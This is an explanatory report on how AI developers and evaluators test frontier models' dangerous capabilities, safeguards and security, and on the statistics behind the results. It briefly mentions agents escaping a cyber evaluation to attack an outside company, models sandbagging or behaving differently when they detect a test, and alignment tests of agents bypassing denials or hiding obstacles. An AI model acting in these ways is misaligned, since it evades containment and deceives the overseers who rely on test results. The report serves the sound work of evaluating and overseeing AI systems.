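# How AI developers measure the capabilities and security of their own models, and how outsiders can check the results

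## What do developers measure, and on which model?

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and the other companies that build the largest AI models test their own models during training, before their staff start to work with them, and before customers get them. The results help decide whether a model moves to the next stage. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the company held back a model called GPT-6.1 Astra in the autumn of 2026 because it needed more time to meet its own safety standards. Companies keep most of the evidence behind such decisions internal.

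A model is stored as a very large file of numbers, called weights, which training adjusts until the model produces useful output. Anyone who copies the weights has the model. A model's capability, loosely called its power, covers which tasks it can complete, how hard they are, and how reliably it completes them. A capability evaluation tests what a model can do, as distinct from what it tends to do.

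### Training compute as a stand-in

Lawmakers who wanted to regulate powerful models needed a threshold they could write into law, and they chose training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" if training it took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, which puts it in the class of models with systemic risk (consolidated text on the European Commission's *Article 51* page). A model also falls into this class if technical tests show such capabilities or if the Commission designates it.

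California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, sets a compute threshold ten times higher than the EU's. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an unofficial copy of the enacted text, gives the threshold as 10^26 integer or floating-point operations, counting the original training run and later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The law defines a "frontier model" partly by this threshold, so no test result can bring a model under the law or exempt it. A model trained with 3 × 10^25 operations would be presumed high-impact in the EU but would not be a frontier model in California.

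Compute is a practical measure because a developer can estimate it before training starts and an outsider can check it without running any tests. SB 53 requires the state's Department of Technology to consider both points when it recommends changes to the definitions. The European Commission says its own threshold is meant to capture models that match or exceed the most advanced ones so far, and it estimates the cost of training such a model in the tens of millions.

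Training compute is useful for deciding which models to test, but it is a poor guide to what the tests will find, partly because the same amount produces more capable models as methods improve. The AI Act lists algorithmic improvements and hardware efficiency as reasons to amend its compute threshold. METR, a non-profit that measures what AI models can do, spent 11 weeks in 2026 investigating research at Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models. The Indian Express article *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports METR's estimate that benchmark scores for Anthropic's models had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain this. Compute cutoffs can also miss small specialised models. *Frontier Capability Assessments*, a technical report from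 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, describes developers who let models below a cutoff skip the detailed tests, but makes an exception for models with specialised abilities, such as those trained mainly on biological sequences.

### Four objects of measurement

Developers measure four different things, and a reassuring result on one is weak evidence about the others.

Most safety documents cover capability first. The Frontier Model Forum lists the abilities developers typically look for: helping with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, automating sophisticated cyberattacks, and carrying out AI research autonomously. A fair test needs elicitation, which means trying to bring out a model's full ability through prompts, tools, computing budget or further training. If testers make little effort to do this, a strong model will score low.

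A model's tendencies are separate from its capabilities. For example, a model may be able to delete a company's files but never do so unasked. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes tests of whether AI agents (models that act through tools over many steps) bypass explicit denials, conceal obstacles from users, take destructive actions or carry out unauthorised requests from other agents.

Developers also test the safeguards that stop a capable model from helping with harm, such as trained refusals and filters on inputs and outputs. These tests measure how much work a determined user needs to get past the safeguards. The difference from testing capability is easiest to see when one model comes in two versions. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) explains in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model, but Mythos has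 more permissive safeguards, mainly in biology and cybersecurity. One capability test can therefore cover both versions, but their resistance to misuse has to be tested separately.

Security covers protecting the weights from theft and containing the model in its test environment. Other safeguards depend on both. For example, a thief who has the weights can train away the model's refusals and run it without filters. Containment became a public issue in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents escaped a cyber evaluation and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI now tests containment by having teams of its strongest models try to reach the live internet, escape security boundaries, or contact agents they should be isolated from.

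This report covers capability, safeguards and security, and discusses models' tendencies only where they affect how a test result should be read. For example, a model might deliberately underperform (sandbagging), leading the tester to record an ability as missing. It might also recognise that it is being tested and act differently as a result (evaluation awareness). Whether such behaviour makes a model look better or worse isn't obvious in advance. OpenAI found that models that often reason about a test's purpose respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable test cases, so the test made them look worse than they were. Models that did better on the test still tended to do better in real use, so the test is still somewhat useful for comparing models.

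### From checkpoint to release

Training usually has two phases. In pre-training, the model learns to predict large amounts of text and other data. In post-training, the developer trains it further by fine-tuning on chosen examples and by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever led to good scores. During training, the developer saves checkpoints, which are copies of the model's weights at particular points.

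The Frontier Model Forum notes that benchmarks (standard sets of test questions or tasks) may not be informative on early checkpoints, before fine-tuning. Developers can instead track perplexity, which measures how well the model predicts the next piece of a scientific or technical text, and add benchmarks that take few resources to run as the model becomes able to attempt them. A jump compared with earlier generations is a reason to test more thoroughly. So is an unexpectedly low score, because the test may be broken or the model may be underperforming on purpose. Nobody can yet reliably predict the final model's abilities from these early results.

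In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026), OpenAI said developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally, this would be a safety case, the kind of evidence-based argument about risk that the aviation and nuclear power industries use, but OpenAI says it is still working towards that goal.

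The main round of tests begins once a developer has a near-final candidate. The Forum estimates that automated comparisons with older models take days, and that closer study of a model near a threshold of concern takes from a few days to a couple of weeks. OpenAI divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment, and requires a safety review before a model moves to the next stage.

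*AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) defines internal deployment as making a system available exclusively within the developer's own organisation. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues) says that companies use their most advanced models internally for weeks or months before a possible release, and that Anthropic used Mythos Preview, a model with advanced cyber abilities, internally for at least six weeks before announcing it.

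California's SB 53 requires a public transparency report only when a developer deploys a model, which the law defines as making it available to a third party. For internal use, a large developer sends the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of its risk assessments, every three months by default, which the public has no right to see under the state's records law. There may therefore be no public document describing the strongest model at a given time.

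Testing also continues after release. The Forum describes developers who start with limited deployments, such as to trusted partners, while continuing their own evaluations. OpenAI uses observations from real use to check what its fixed tests missed.

### The tested version and the version in use

The model in a test report may therefore differ somewhat from the one people use, and further training is one reason. One of the unreleased models that METR saw at Anthropic, code-named Model 3, finished its training run in August–September 2026, according to The Indian Express. METR tested an early version, and by November Anthropic had released a variant as Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2. According to a passage quoted by thezvi, the early version "was stronger on AI R&D capabilities than the released model". He thinks it plausible that Anthropic weakened the release on purpose to stay under a threshold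 in its own policy. That is conjecture, and ordinary post-training can also raise some abilities and lower others. Either way, METR's result describes a model that customers don't have but Anthropic may well still have.

The software around a model, which testers call the harness, also changes what the model can do by giving it tools, memory and instructions. Stix and colleagues count prompts and retrieval databases as part of an AI system because they strongly affect its capabilities. Expert teams that tried Mythos 5.2 on biological tasks ran into significant operational problems, which Anthropic attributed partly to the product and its tools and not necessarily to the model. A better harness might have raised the teams' scores without any change to the model's weights.

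To find out what a model can do, testers generally want its safeguards off, because a refusal looks like an inability in the score. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 describes tests of the model as an agent without the additional safeguards it has in production. For a simulated covert influence campaign, Anthropic used a "helpful-only" variant with reduced safety training. To find out what a member of the public could get from the product, testers need all the safeguards on, but the results may then come from more than one model. Fable 5.2 falls back to an older model, Opus 4.8, when its cyber safeguards require it, so a cyber test through the public product could partly score Opus 4.8.

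Stix and colleagues point out that a company's internal copy of a model may have different safeguards and wider permissions than the public version, though they concede that outsiders know very little about this.

The choice of models affects trends as well as single scores. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi reports that the estimated speedup in Anthropic's progress was about 1.7 times with the models in an earlier system card, and about 1.9 times once METR included recent internal models. He writes that with public models alone, one could still argue for a single jump followed by a return to the old pace.

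SB 53 partly addresses changed versions by requiring new disclosures for a "substantially modified" model. It leaves each large developer to explain in its own framework how it decides what counts as substantial.

### Thresholds, frameworks and the documents that report on them

The practice goes back to 2023. Before OpenAI released GPT-4 in March of that year, it let the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit whose evaluation team later became METR, test whether early versions could copy themselves and acquire resources without human help. The testers found the model ineffective at this, but they could not fine-tune it and never had the final version, which OpenAI described as better in some relevant respects, such as the length of text it could handle. The gap between tested and released versions is therefore as old as the practice. In September 2023 Anthropic published the first Responsible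 Scaling Policy, which tied stronger protections to set levels of ability, and OpenAI followed in December with its Preparedness Framework. The White House also obtained voluntary commitments on AI safety from leading companies that year.

Documents of this type are now called safety frameworks, and Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft have them too. They centre on capability thresholds, which are levels of ability, set in advance by the developer, at which a model needs stronger protections. The Frontier Model Forum gives the example of a model that could significantly help people with basic technical training to create and deploy a weapon of mass destruction. When a model reaches a threshold, some frameworks prescribe particular safeguards, while others call for a second assessment of the risk that remains once safeguards are in place. California now requires large developers to publish a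 framework and comply with it, but lets them set the thresholds.

A threshold finding applies to a particular model, and closely related models can get different findings. thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's determination that both versions of GPT-6.2 meet its "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity, but only Astra meets the "High" threshold for AI self-improvement. A finding can also be based on future models. Anthropic's threshold for AI research applies where the company will "observe or expect" a certain acceleration, and the day after releasing Mythos 5.2, Anthropic declared that threshold met on the basis of future models.

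Developers report such findings in a system card, the document released with a model. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has separate parts for internal deployment, for capabilities in each risk category, and for safeguards. Google splits this material between a 14-page model card and a 217-page safety and security report, according to thezvi's *Gemini 4 Argon*. Under SB 53, a system card can also serve as the mandatory transparency report, provided that a large developer summarises its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, and how far outside evaluators took part.

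A risk report is a developer's periodic argument about the danger from its models taken together, including unreleased ones, so it can cover the months of internal use before any system card. Maheshwari and colleagues want a new report whenever a company puts a substantially more capable or riskier model to internal use. They have written a common standard meant to satisfy California's law, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI.

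Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, which has a redacted public version and a private one, assesses the models the company had on 15 July. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from those models was low, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed an early-warning threshold. By the time the review appeared on 5 November, Anthropic had finished training Model 3 and its successor, Model 4. A judgement about the July models does not establish how risky either of them is.

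## How does a company test whether a model can do something dangerous?

Anthropic built its safety framework on what it calls "if-then" commitments, and tests have to establish whether the "if" condition is met, meaning that a model has reached a capability threshold. Developers cannot run the most direct test, which would have someone build a weapon or attack a working network with the model's help. Instead, they describe a route to harm, set a threshold on it, choose tasks that stand in for the harmful act, run the model on those tasks, score it, and judge whether it has reached the threshold. Every step rests on an assumption, and a mistake in an early step carries through to the judgement even if the company runs the tests well.

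### Describing the threat and setting the threshold

According to the Frontier Model Forum, developers work with domain experts to write threat scenarios, which describe how an attack could unfold and cause severe harm. The scenarios usually draw on historical data and on what experts expect models to be able to do. Their details affect which tests a company chooses, because building a weapon takes different skills from stealing one. A company that considered only building could measure those skills well and still miss the danger of theft. This step assumes that the experts have thought of the routes that matter. Past attacks are a limited guide because the attackers had no such models to help them.

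A threshold then specifies what kind of attacker the company is worried about and how much help from the model is too much. Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, CB-1 and CB-2. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) gives the wording in force from 8 July 2026.

CB-1 concerns weapons that already exist in some form and have serious potential for catastrophic damage. A model reaches CB-1 if it can "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" to make or obtain such weapons and deploy them. Anthropic's example of a basic background is an undergraduate degree in science, technology, engineering or mathematics.

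CB-2 concerns novel weapons and a much better equipped attacker. A model reaches this threshold if it can functionally replace the scarce human expertise that is currently the main barrier to developing such weapons. Anthropic gives the example of a team with millions of dollars and support from recent PhDs from top international programmes. With the model, the team could get from design to deployment without recruiting any of the world's leading specialists, of whom there are something like hundreds. The weapon would have to be capable of consequences at least comparable to those of COVID-19.

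A footnote to CB-2 also sets a fixed baseline, in which the team without the model has access only to the best AI models of 2023. If Anthropic instead compared each new model with the one before it, a series of small improvements could add up to a very dangerous model without any single step looking significant.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, in its April 2025 version, defines two levels of cyber capability, "High" and "Critical". A model is High if it removes existing bottlenecks to scaling up cyber operations, either by automating whole operations against reasonably hardened targets or by automating the discovery and exploitation of vulnerabilities that matter in practice. A model is Critical if, with tools but no human help, it can produce working zero-day exploits at every severity level against many hardened critical systems in real use. A zero-day exploit uses a flaw that the software's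 maker doesn't yet know about. A model is also Critical if it can devise and carry out novel attacks on hardened targets from start to finish, given only a high-level goal. A High model needs safeguards before release, and a Critical one needs them during development as well.

Anthropic's thresholds specify the attacker, while OpenAI's specify the target and how much of the work the model does by itself. None of the four thresholds is defined by a score on a particular test. Anthropic acknowledges that it can't yet give highly specific detail in advance about which evaluations will decide whether a model has passed a threshold. That is understandable when tests go out of date within months, but it means two honest assessors could look at the same results and disagree about whether the model's help was "significant".

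Thresholds also change. Anthropic (2026) notes in its public log of policy changes that it revised CB-2 in May 2026 "to better track the threat model of concern". Anyone comparing judgements from before and after that date has to check that they refer to the same definition.

### Choosing tasks that stand in for the act

Companies most often choose tasks by looking for a bottleneck, a step that experts believe stops most would-be attackers. If the bottleneck is novices' lack of practical laboratory skill, the company tests whether the model can supply that skill. If it can't, the company can conclude that the risk is low without simulating the whole attack.

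This only works if the experts picked the right bottleneck. The Frontier Model Forum gives the example of a model that fails at thinking up new biological threats but could still help in ways nobody tested. An attacker could also combine two models that would each fail the test alone, one good at ideas and the other at implementation.

After choosing which abilities to test, the company has to decide how to test them. The main methods vary widely in cost and in how closely they resemble the dangerous act itself.

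| Kind of test | What happens | Cost | Closeness to the real act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question set | The model answers written questions and software marks the answers | Low, so developers can repeat it often | Distant: it covers knowledge but not its use |
| Automated agent task | The model uses tools to complete a self-contained job, such as breaking into one practice system | Low per run once someone has built the task | Partial: one skill in isolation |
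| Expert red-teaming | Specialists try to get dangerous help from the model and judge what it gives them | High in expert time, and hard to repeat exactly | Closer, though usually nobody carries out the plan |
| Simulated network | The model attacks a series of connected computers | High to build, moderate to run | Close for cyberattacks, if the network has realistic defences |
| Controlled trial | People attempt real tasks, some with the model and some without | Very high: many participants over days or weeks | Closest for physical work, but with harmless substitutes |

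Companies usually combine several of these methods. When Anthropic assessed Claude Opus 4 in 2025 against the threshold that preceded CB-1, it used knowledge questions about biological weapons, long virology tasks, expert red-teaming, and trials of how much the model helped people plan to acquire such a weapon, among other tests. Anthropic could not rule out that the model gave dangerous help, so it released Opus 4 with the stronger protections. It now promises to keep or improve these protections for models that reach CB-1.

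Knowledge questions are much less useful for CB-2. World-leading specialists stand out largely for their judgement about which ideas will work, which is hard to test with fixed-answer questions. In its assessment of Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic relied mostly on red-teaming, in which the model fell short on strategic judgement, expert-level ideas and well-calibrated technical advice. This is probably the right evidence to look at, but only three experts gave feedback on chemical weapons, so the findings there depended heavily on who they were.

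In its system cards of late 2025, OpenAI reported three types of test for its High cyber level: "capture-the-flag" challenges, in which the model has to break into a practice system and retrieve a hidden piece of text; attacks on known vulnerabilities in web applications; and simulated networks. The Critical level is harder to test with prepared exercises, because its definition refers to many hardened systems in real use.

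### Running the tests and scoring them

A test of what an attacker could do with a model has to reflect the effort the attacker would make. Besides reducing a model's refusals, developers sometimes train the test version further in the area of concern, according to the Frontier Model Forum. How far they should go depends on the threat, since a well-funded group might be able to remove a model's safety training, while a lone amateur would probably rely on tricks found online. Developers assume that their testers get at least as much out of the model as the attacker would, but this assumption can be wrong for mundane reasons. Anthropic admitted in October 2024 that some of its evaluations had lacked basic techniques, such as having the model reason in writing before it answers or taking the best of several attempts, though it thought it was unlikely to have greatly underestimated what the model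 could do.

A test result that is accurate on release day can understate the model's abilities a few months later, because outsiders keep finding better prompts and tools for the same model. The Forum suggests leaving a margin for these improvements or giving a result an expiry date.

A model's test results also depend on how much computing it may use. Developers measure this in tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, normally limits its short cyber tasks to 2.5 million tokens each so that it can compare models over time. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May 2026, reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 succeeded every time on five of the six longest tasks under this limit. Without the limit, it also solved the sixth on every attempt, so its failures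 on that task under the limit reflected the token budget as much as the model's ability.

Developers need a baseline to interpret scores, and they often use the performance of human experts. If a novice using the model performs well below expert level on the key tasks, developers can take this as evidence that the bottleneck remains. As the Forum points out, this assumes that the risk becomes unacceptable only close to expert level. An attacker who can tolerate many failures may not need to be that good.

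The expert's score also depends on the test conditions. In an automated test of Mythos 5.1 on modelling and designing RNA sequences, Anthropic told the human participants to spend no more than two to three hours, and gave the model up to two hours of tool use and a million tokens. These conditions may not be equal, and looser limits on either side could have changed the comparison.

### Judging whether the model has reached the threshold

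The easiest way to judge a new model is to compare it with an older one. In the system card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic says the model is not more capable overall than Claude Fable 5, which it had already assessed. It argued similarly that Claude Opus 4.8 did not advance the frontier beyond its most capable model. But any mistake in the earlier assessment carries over to the new one. Such comparisons can also miss a model that is weaker overall but stronger in one dangerous field, which is why the Frontier Model Forum recommends benchmarks from the relevant field as well as general ones.

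If a comparison can't rule out the danger, the company tests the model on the attack's bottlenecks. If the model clears every bottleneck the company can identify, the company tests it in a simulation of a large part of the attack. In practice, developers often run these tests in parallel. Each test is meant to rule out the danger. Failing to do so doesn't prove that the model is dangerous, but it may be enough for the company to apply stronger safeguards as a precaution, as Anthropic did with Opus 4.

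This arrangement makes sense when most models are far below the threshold. As models improve, the cheap tests can no longer rule out dangerous capabilities, so companies base their judgement on a few expensive ones that they can't easily repeat for every release.

A good simulation measures uplift, which is how much better people do with the model than without it. To estimate the risk, a company also needs to know how many people might attempt an attack, how likely they are to try, and how often they would succeed outside the test. The Forum says there is no agreed method for this, and some developers use structured surveys of experts and forecasters instead. The final judgement therefore includes assumptions about people that the company can't check by testing the model.

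### A biology trial with 153 novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of this kind. The researchers recruited 153 people in the Boston area with very little laboratory experience. An independent statistician randomly assigned 77 of them to use AI models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. The participants worked without guidance in a real laboratory for eight weeks in the summer of 2025, in 39 four-hour sessions.

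The participants attempted five tasks that together modelled producing a virus from a known genetic sequence, using a harmless virus as a substitute. The main measure was how many participants completed the three core tasks: growing cells, assembling pieces of DNA, and producing the virus. The AI group could choose among the leading models of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, all without the safety classifiers that normally screen conversations. The staff who assessed the samples didn't know which group each came from.

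Four people in the AI group (5.2%) completed the core tasks, compared with five in the internet group (6.6%). This does not suggest that AI gave a large benefit, but with so few successes it is also weak evidence against one. The researchers had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. They calculated that, at the rates they saw, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

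The results for individual tasks were a little more informative. In cell culture, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded against 55.3% of the internet group, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. The AI group also did better at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps. Hong and colleagues then pooled the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI access made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. That range includes both a drop in success and more than a doubling, but the estimated probability of some benefit was about 85%. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the measure they had registered in advance.

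The same models outperformed experts on some written tests of biology, but the novices often couldn't use that knowledge, so this result doesn't mean the benchmarks were simply wrong. The models frequently suggested incorrect DNA sequences and materials for the cloning task, and a beginner was unlikely to notice. Four in ten people in the AI group never uploaded an image to a model. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because watching someone handle cells teaches things that a written answer doesn't.

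The participants match the people in Anthropic's definition of CB-1 fairly well, since most were undergraduates and most studied science or engineering. But the definition also covers groups, and these participants worked alone and only during the sessions. Hong and colleagues also supplied the laboratory and materials, which removed obstacles that a real attacker would face, and they tested the steps separately instead of asking anyone to complete a whole project. These differences affect the result in opposite directions, and nobody knows by how much. Even an exact figure for the uplift wouldn't settle whether a model meets CB-1, because Anthropic hasn't said whether a 1.4-fold improvement would count as significant help.

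The trial is even weaker evidence about later models. The participants started with models such as Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and OpenAI's o3, and got GPT-5 only in the last weeks. By the time the paper appeared in February 2026, Anthropic had released Claude Opus 4.6. Better models and more practised users could overcome the weaknesses that Hong and colleagues observed, such as wrong sequences and users who didn't know what to ask. They warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case, and mention newer biology-specific systems that make fewer errors of this type.

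Repeating the trial for each new model would fix the problem, but companies release models faster than anyone can run eight-week laboratory studies. The Frontier Model Forum, which helped fund this trial, suggests running such studies periodically to assess the general level of risk and using the results to calibrate cheaper tests. The calibration will hold only if the relation between benchmark scores and practical help stays roughly the same, and better models might change that relation.

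### A simulated attack in 32 steps

Cyber tests avoid some of these difficulties because the model can carry out the attack itself, on computers that testers built for the purpose. No model could complete AISI's expert-level capture-the-flag tasks before April 2025. A year later, Anthropic's Mythos Preview succeeded on them 73% of the time, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. But these tasks, like most cyber tests, are still fairly narrow. Each covers a particular skill, while a real attack requires chaining dozens of steps across many machines and recovering when something goes wrong.

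*CyScenarioBench*, by the security company Irregular, reports that models commonly do well on separate tasks but fail when they have to put them in sequence or correct errors caused by their own actions. Irregular concludes that single-task tests underestimate the risk. The pattern seems to suggest the opposite, since a model that can do the separate tasks but can't combine them would look more dangerous on single-task tests than it is. Either way, adding up scores on separate tasks is a poor way to estimate how well a model would perform the full sequence.

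To test the whole sequence, AISI built The Last Ones, a simulated company network of the kind testers call a cyber range. The attack has 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking it over completely, and AISI estimates that it would take a human about 20 hours. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes the set-up. The model has to extract sensitive data from a protected internal database, which requires stealing credentials, moving between machines and analysing unfamiliar software. It runs in a simple harness that provides standard security tools and condenses the record of earlier work when it gets too long. The steps are grouped into nine milestones, so a model that doesn't reach the database still gets credit for partial progress.

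In April 2026, AISI reported that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the whole attack, in 3 of 10 attempts, each limited to 100 million tokens. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. In May, AISI reported that a newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview finished in 6 of 10 attempts. GPT-5.5 finished in 3 of 10. With ten attempts each, chance could explain a difference of this size.

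The change was clearer on a second range, Cooling Tower, which centres on the technology that controls industrial equipment. The April version of Mythos Preview never completed it, but the May checkpoint did so in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI had been careful not to treat the earlier failure as evidence that the model was weak at attacking industrial systems. The model had got stuck in the ordinary office-computing part of the network, so it had hardly been tested on them.

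The Last Ones leaves out much of what makes real attacks difficult. The network is small, and the model starts with access to it, so the range doesn't test whether the model could break in. There are no active defenders and few of the defensive tools that companies often have. The model also isn't penalized for actions that would set off security alerts, whereas a real attacker might be locked out within minutes of setting them off. AISI concludes that Mythos Preview can at least attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own once someone has given it access, but says it can't tell whether the model could attack well-defended ones.

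Other features of the test may make the models look weaker than they are. The models were still making progress at 100 million tokens, and AISI expects that they would have got further with a larger budget. A more elaborate harness might also help. So results on the range probably overstate what a model could do against a well-defended company, and may understate what it could do against a poorly defended one.

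This makes the result limited evidence of whether a model has reached one of OpenAI's levels. Under the 2025 definition, a model can reach High by automating whole operations against "reasonably hardened" targets, and Critical also refers to hardened targets. Completing an undefended range shows that a model can sustain a long attack, but not that it could do so against hardened targets. It is also weak evidence that a model can find and exploit vulnerabilities in real systems, which is the other route to each level. A company would also need evidence from defended networks or real software.

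People also disagree about what such scores mean for actual harm. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, reviewed the public evidence on Mythos Preview and noted that sceptics point to GPT-5.5, which does about as well on a range of cyber benchmarks but didn't lead to a catastrophe when it launched. This is a fair objection to treating a benchmark score as a forecast of harm. It is much weaker as evidence that the models lack the ability, because safeguards, alert defenders or a lack of interested attackers could equally explain why no catastrophe followed.

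Undefended ranges may not stay useful for long. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* argues that capture-the-flag tests may be close to saturation, the point at which the best models all score near the maximum, and calls for environments with active defenders. RAND also saw one model build on progress that another model had made on the same system. RAND is concerned about real systems that their owners have only partly repaired, but the same problem affects testing, because testers who don't restore the network between runs may credit one model with another's work.

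AISI says it is developing new ranges with active defences. There are also few ranges, and they stay the same, because experts have to build each one by hand. *RangeFactory* (2026) describes a system of AI agents that assembles ranges automatically from existing single-vulnerability exercises. The system produced 1,148 working ranges based on 287 attack chains. Leading models were much better at breaking into the early machines in these ranges than at continuing the attack through the rest of the network.

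## How precise are the capability figures?

Mythos Preview completed AISI's 32-step simulated attack in 3 of 10 attempts, and a newer checkpoint completed it in 6 of 10. Attempts this long are expensive to run, which limits their number, and a success rate from only ten attempts is imprecise however good the test is. Time horizons and capability indices are also based on counts like these, plus further assumptions.

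### What ten attempts can establish

Even if a model has a fixed chance of completing the attack, the number of successes will vary from one set of ten attempts to the next. Testers can express this uncertainty as a 95% confidence interval, a range calculated by a method that captures the true rate about 95% of the time. The Wilson interval works well for small samples. For an observed success rate p in n attempts, with z = 1.96, its two ends are:

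(p + z²/2n ± z·√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

The interval runs from about 11% to 60% for 3 successes in 10, and from about 31% to 83% for 6 in 10. Two rates can differ even if their intervals overlap, so it's better to compare them directly. If both checkpoints were equally good, their nine successes in 20 attempts would still split at least this unevenly about 37% of the time. AISI would need about 42 attempts with each checkpoint to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between true success rates of 30% and 60%.

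When a model fails every attempt, the useful figure is the highest success rate that is still plausible given those failures. A model with success rate p fails n times in a row with probability (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives an upper bound of roughly 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 20 is about 3. The approximation is a little high for small samples. After ten failures it gives 30%, while the exact bound is 26%. A bound of 1% requires about 300 consecutive failures.

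Even a low success rate matters for dangerous abilities, because an attacker may be able to try again. At a 1% success rate, a hundred independent attempts would have a 63% chance of producing at least one success, provided that nobody stopped the attacker first.

Repeating the same task also provides little information about how a model would do on other tasks. For example, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that on tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Six runs on one task are therefore much less informative about GPT-5's general ability than one run on each of six tasks.

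### From success rates to a time horizon

METR's time horizon measures a model's ability by how long tasks take people. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced the 50% time horizon, which is how long people typically take to do tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate.

To estimate it, METR first pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt the tasks. For most tasks, it takes the geometric mean of the successful attempts' times as the task's length. It then runs the model six times on each task, for a total of about 1,000 runs, and fits a logistic curve, which is S-shaped, to the successes and failures. If t is the length of a task, h the model's 50% horizon and β the slope, the probability of success is:

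p(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β · log₂(h/t)))

The formula is easier to use in terms of odds, the probability of success divided by the probability of failure:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = β · log₂(h/t)

For a task as long as the horizon, the right-hand side is zero, so the odds are even and p is 50%. Each time the task length doubles, the logarithm of the odds falls by β.

Claude Opus 4.5 shows how much the slope matters. On METR's older suite, its 50% horizon was 289 minutes and its 80% horizon only 27 minutes, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. The odds of success therefore fell from 4:1 at 27 minutes to 1:1 at 289 minutes, a 10.7-fold increase in task length, or 3.42 doublings. Dividing the natural logarithm of 4 (1.386) by 3.42 gives a slope of about 0.41 per doubling, which means the odds fall by about a third each time a task doubles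 in length.

The two horizons differ tenfold because this slope is shallow. With a slope of 1 and the same 50% horizon, the 80% horizon would have been about 111 minutes. The 80% figure is more relevant to delegating work without checking it, while the 50% figure, or the horizon at an even lower success rate, is more relevant to the threat from an attacker who can make many attempts.

The same curve gives Opus 4.5 a 71% chance of completing a one-hour task, 43% for an eight-hour task and 33% for a sixteen-hour task. Extending the curve to shorter tasks gives a 99% horizon of about seven seconds. That number is meaningless because the suite wasn't built to test which seven-second tasks a model fails. METR doesn't report 99% horizons because measuring them would require many more very short tasks, and the results would be much more sensitive to broken tasks.

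A five-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people about five hours, not to how long a model can work unsupervised. Models are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The human times come from people who were new to the task, so METR compares them to the times of a new hire or a freelancer. Someone who already knew the project would often need less time.

### Putting many benchmarks on one scale

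Most benchmarks lack data on how long their tasks take people, so they can't be used to calculate a time horizon in this way. A capability index instead estimates each benchmark's difficulty from the models' scores. Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* combines many benchmarks into a single scale for comparing models over time.

The usual way to build such an index comes from item response theory, which testing specialists developed to compare people who had taken different exams. Each model has an ability A, and each benchmark has a difficulty D and a slope k. The expected score is:

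score = 1 / (1 + e^(−k(A − D)))

This is the time-horizon curve with an estimated difficulty in place of the logarithm of human time. A computer searches for the abilities, difficulties and slopes that best reproduce the table of known scores. Two models that share no benchmark can still be placed on the same scale if other models' scores link the benchmarks they were tested on.

The formula also corrects for the way scores bunch up near the maximum. If k is 1, a model whose ability equals the benchmark's difficulty will score 50%, a model one unit better will score 73%, and models two and three units better will score 88% and 95%. These three steps are equal on the index, although the first adds 23 percentage points and the last adds only 7.

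The scale has no natural zero or unit. Adding ten to every ability and every difficulty leaves all the predicted scores unchanged, and so does doubling them all while halving the slopes. The people who build an index therefore choose both, for example by assigning values to two models. This means a model at 160 is not twice as capable as a model at 80. The ranking of models is fairly reliable if they differ by more than the margin of error, but the distances between them depend on the logistic formula being right. Even then, equal steps on the index may not be equal steps in what people can do with the model. A few points could be the difference between always failing to write a working exploit and sometimes succeeding, or they could have no practical effect.

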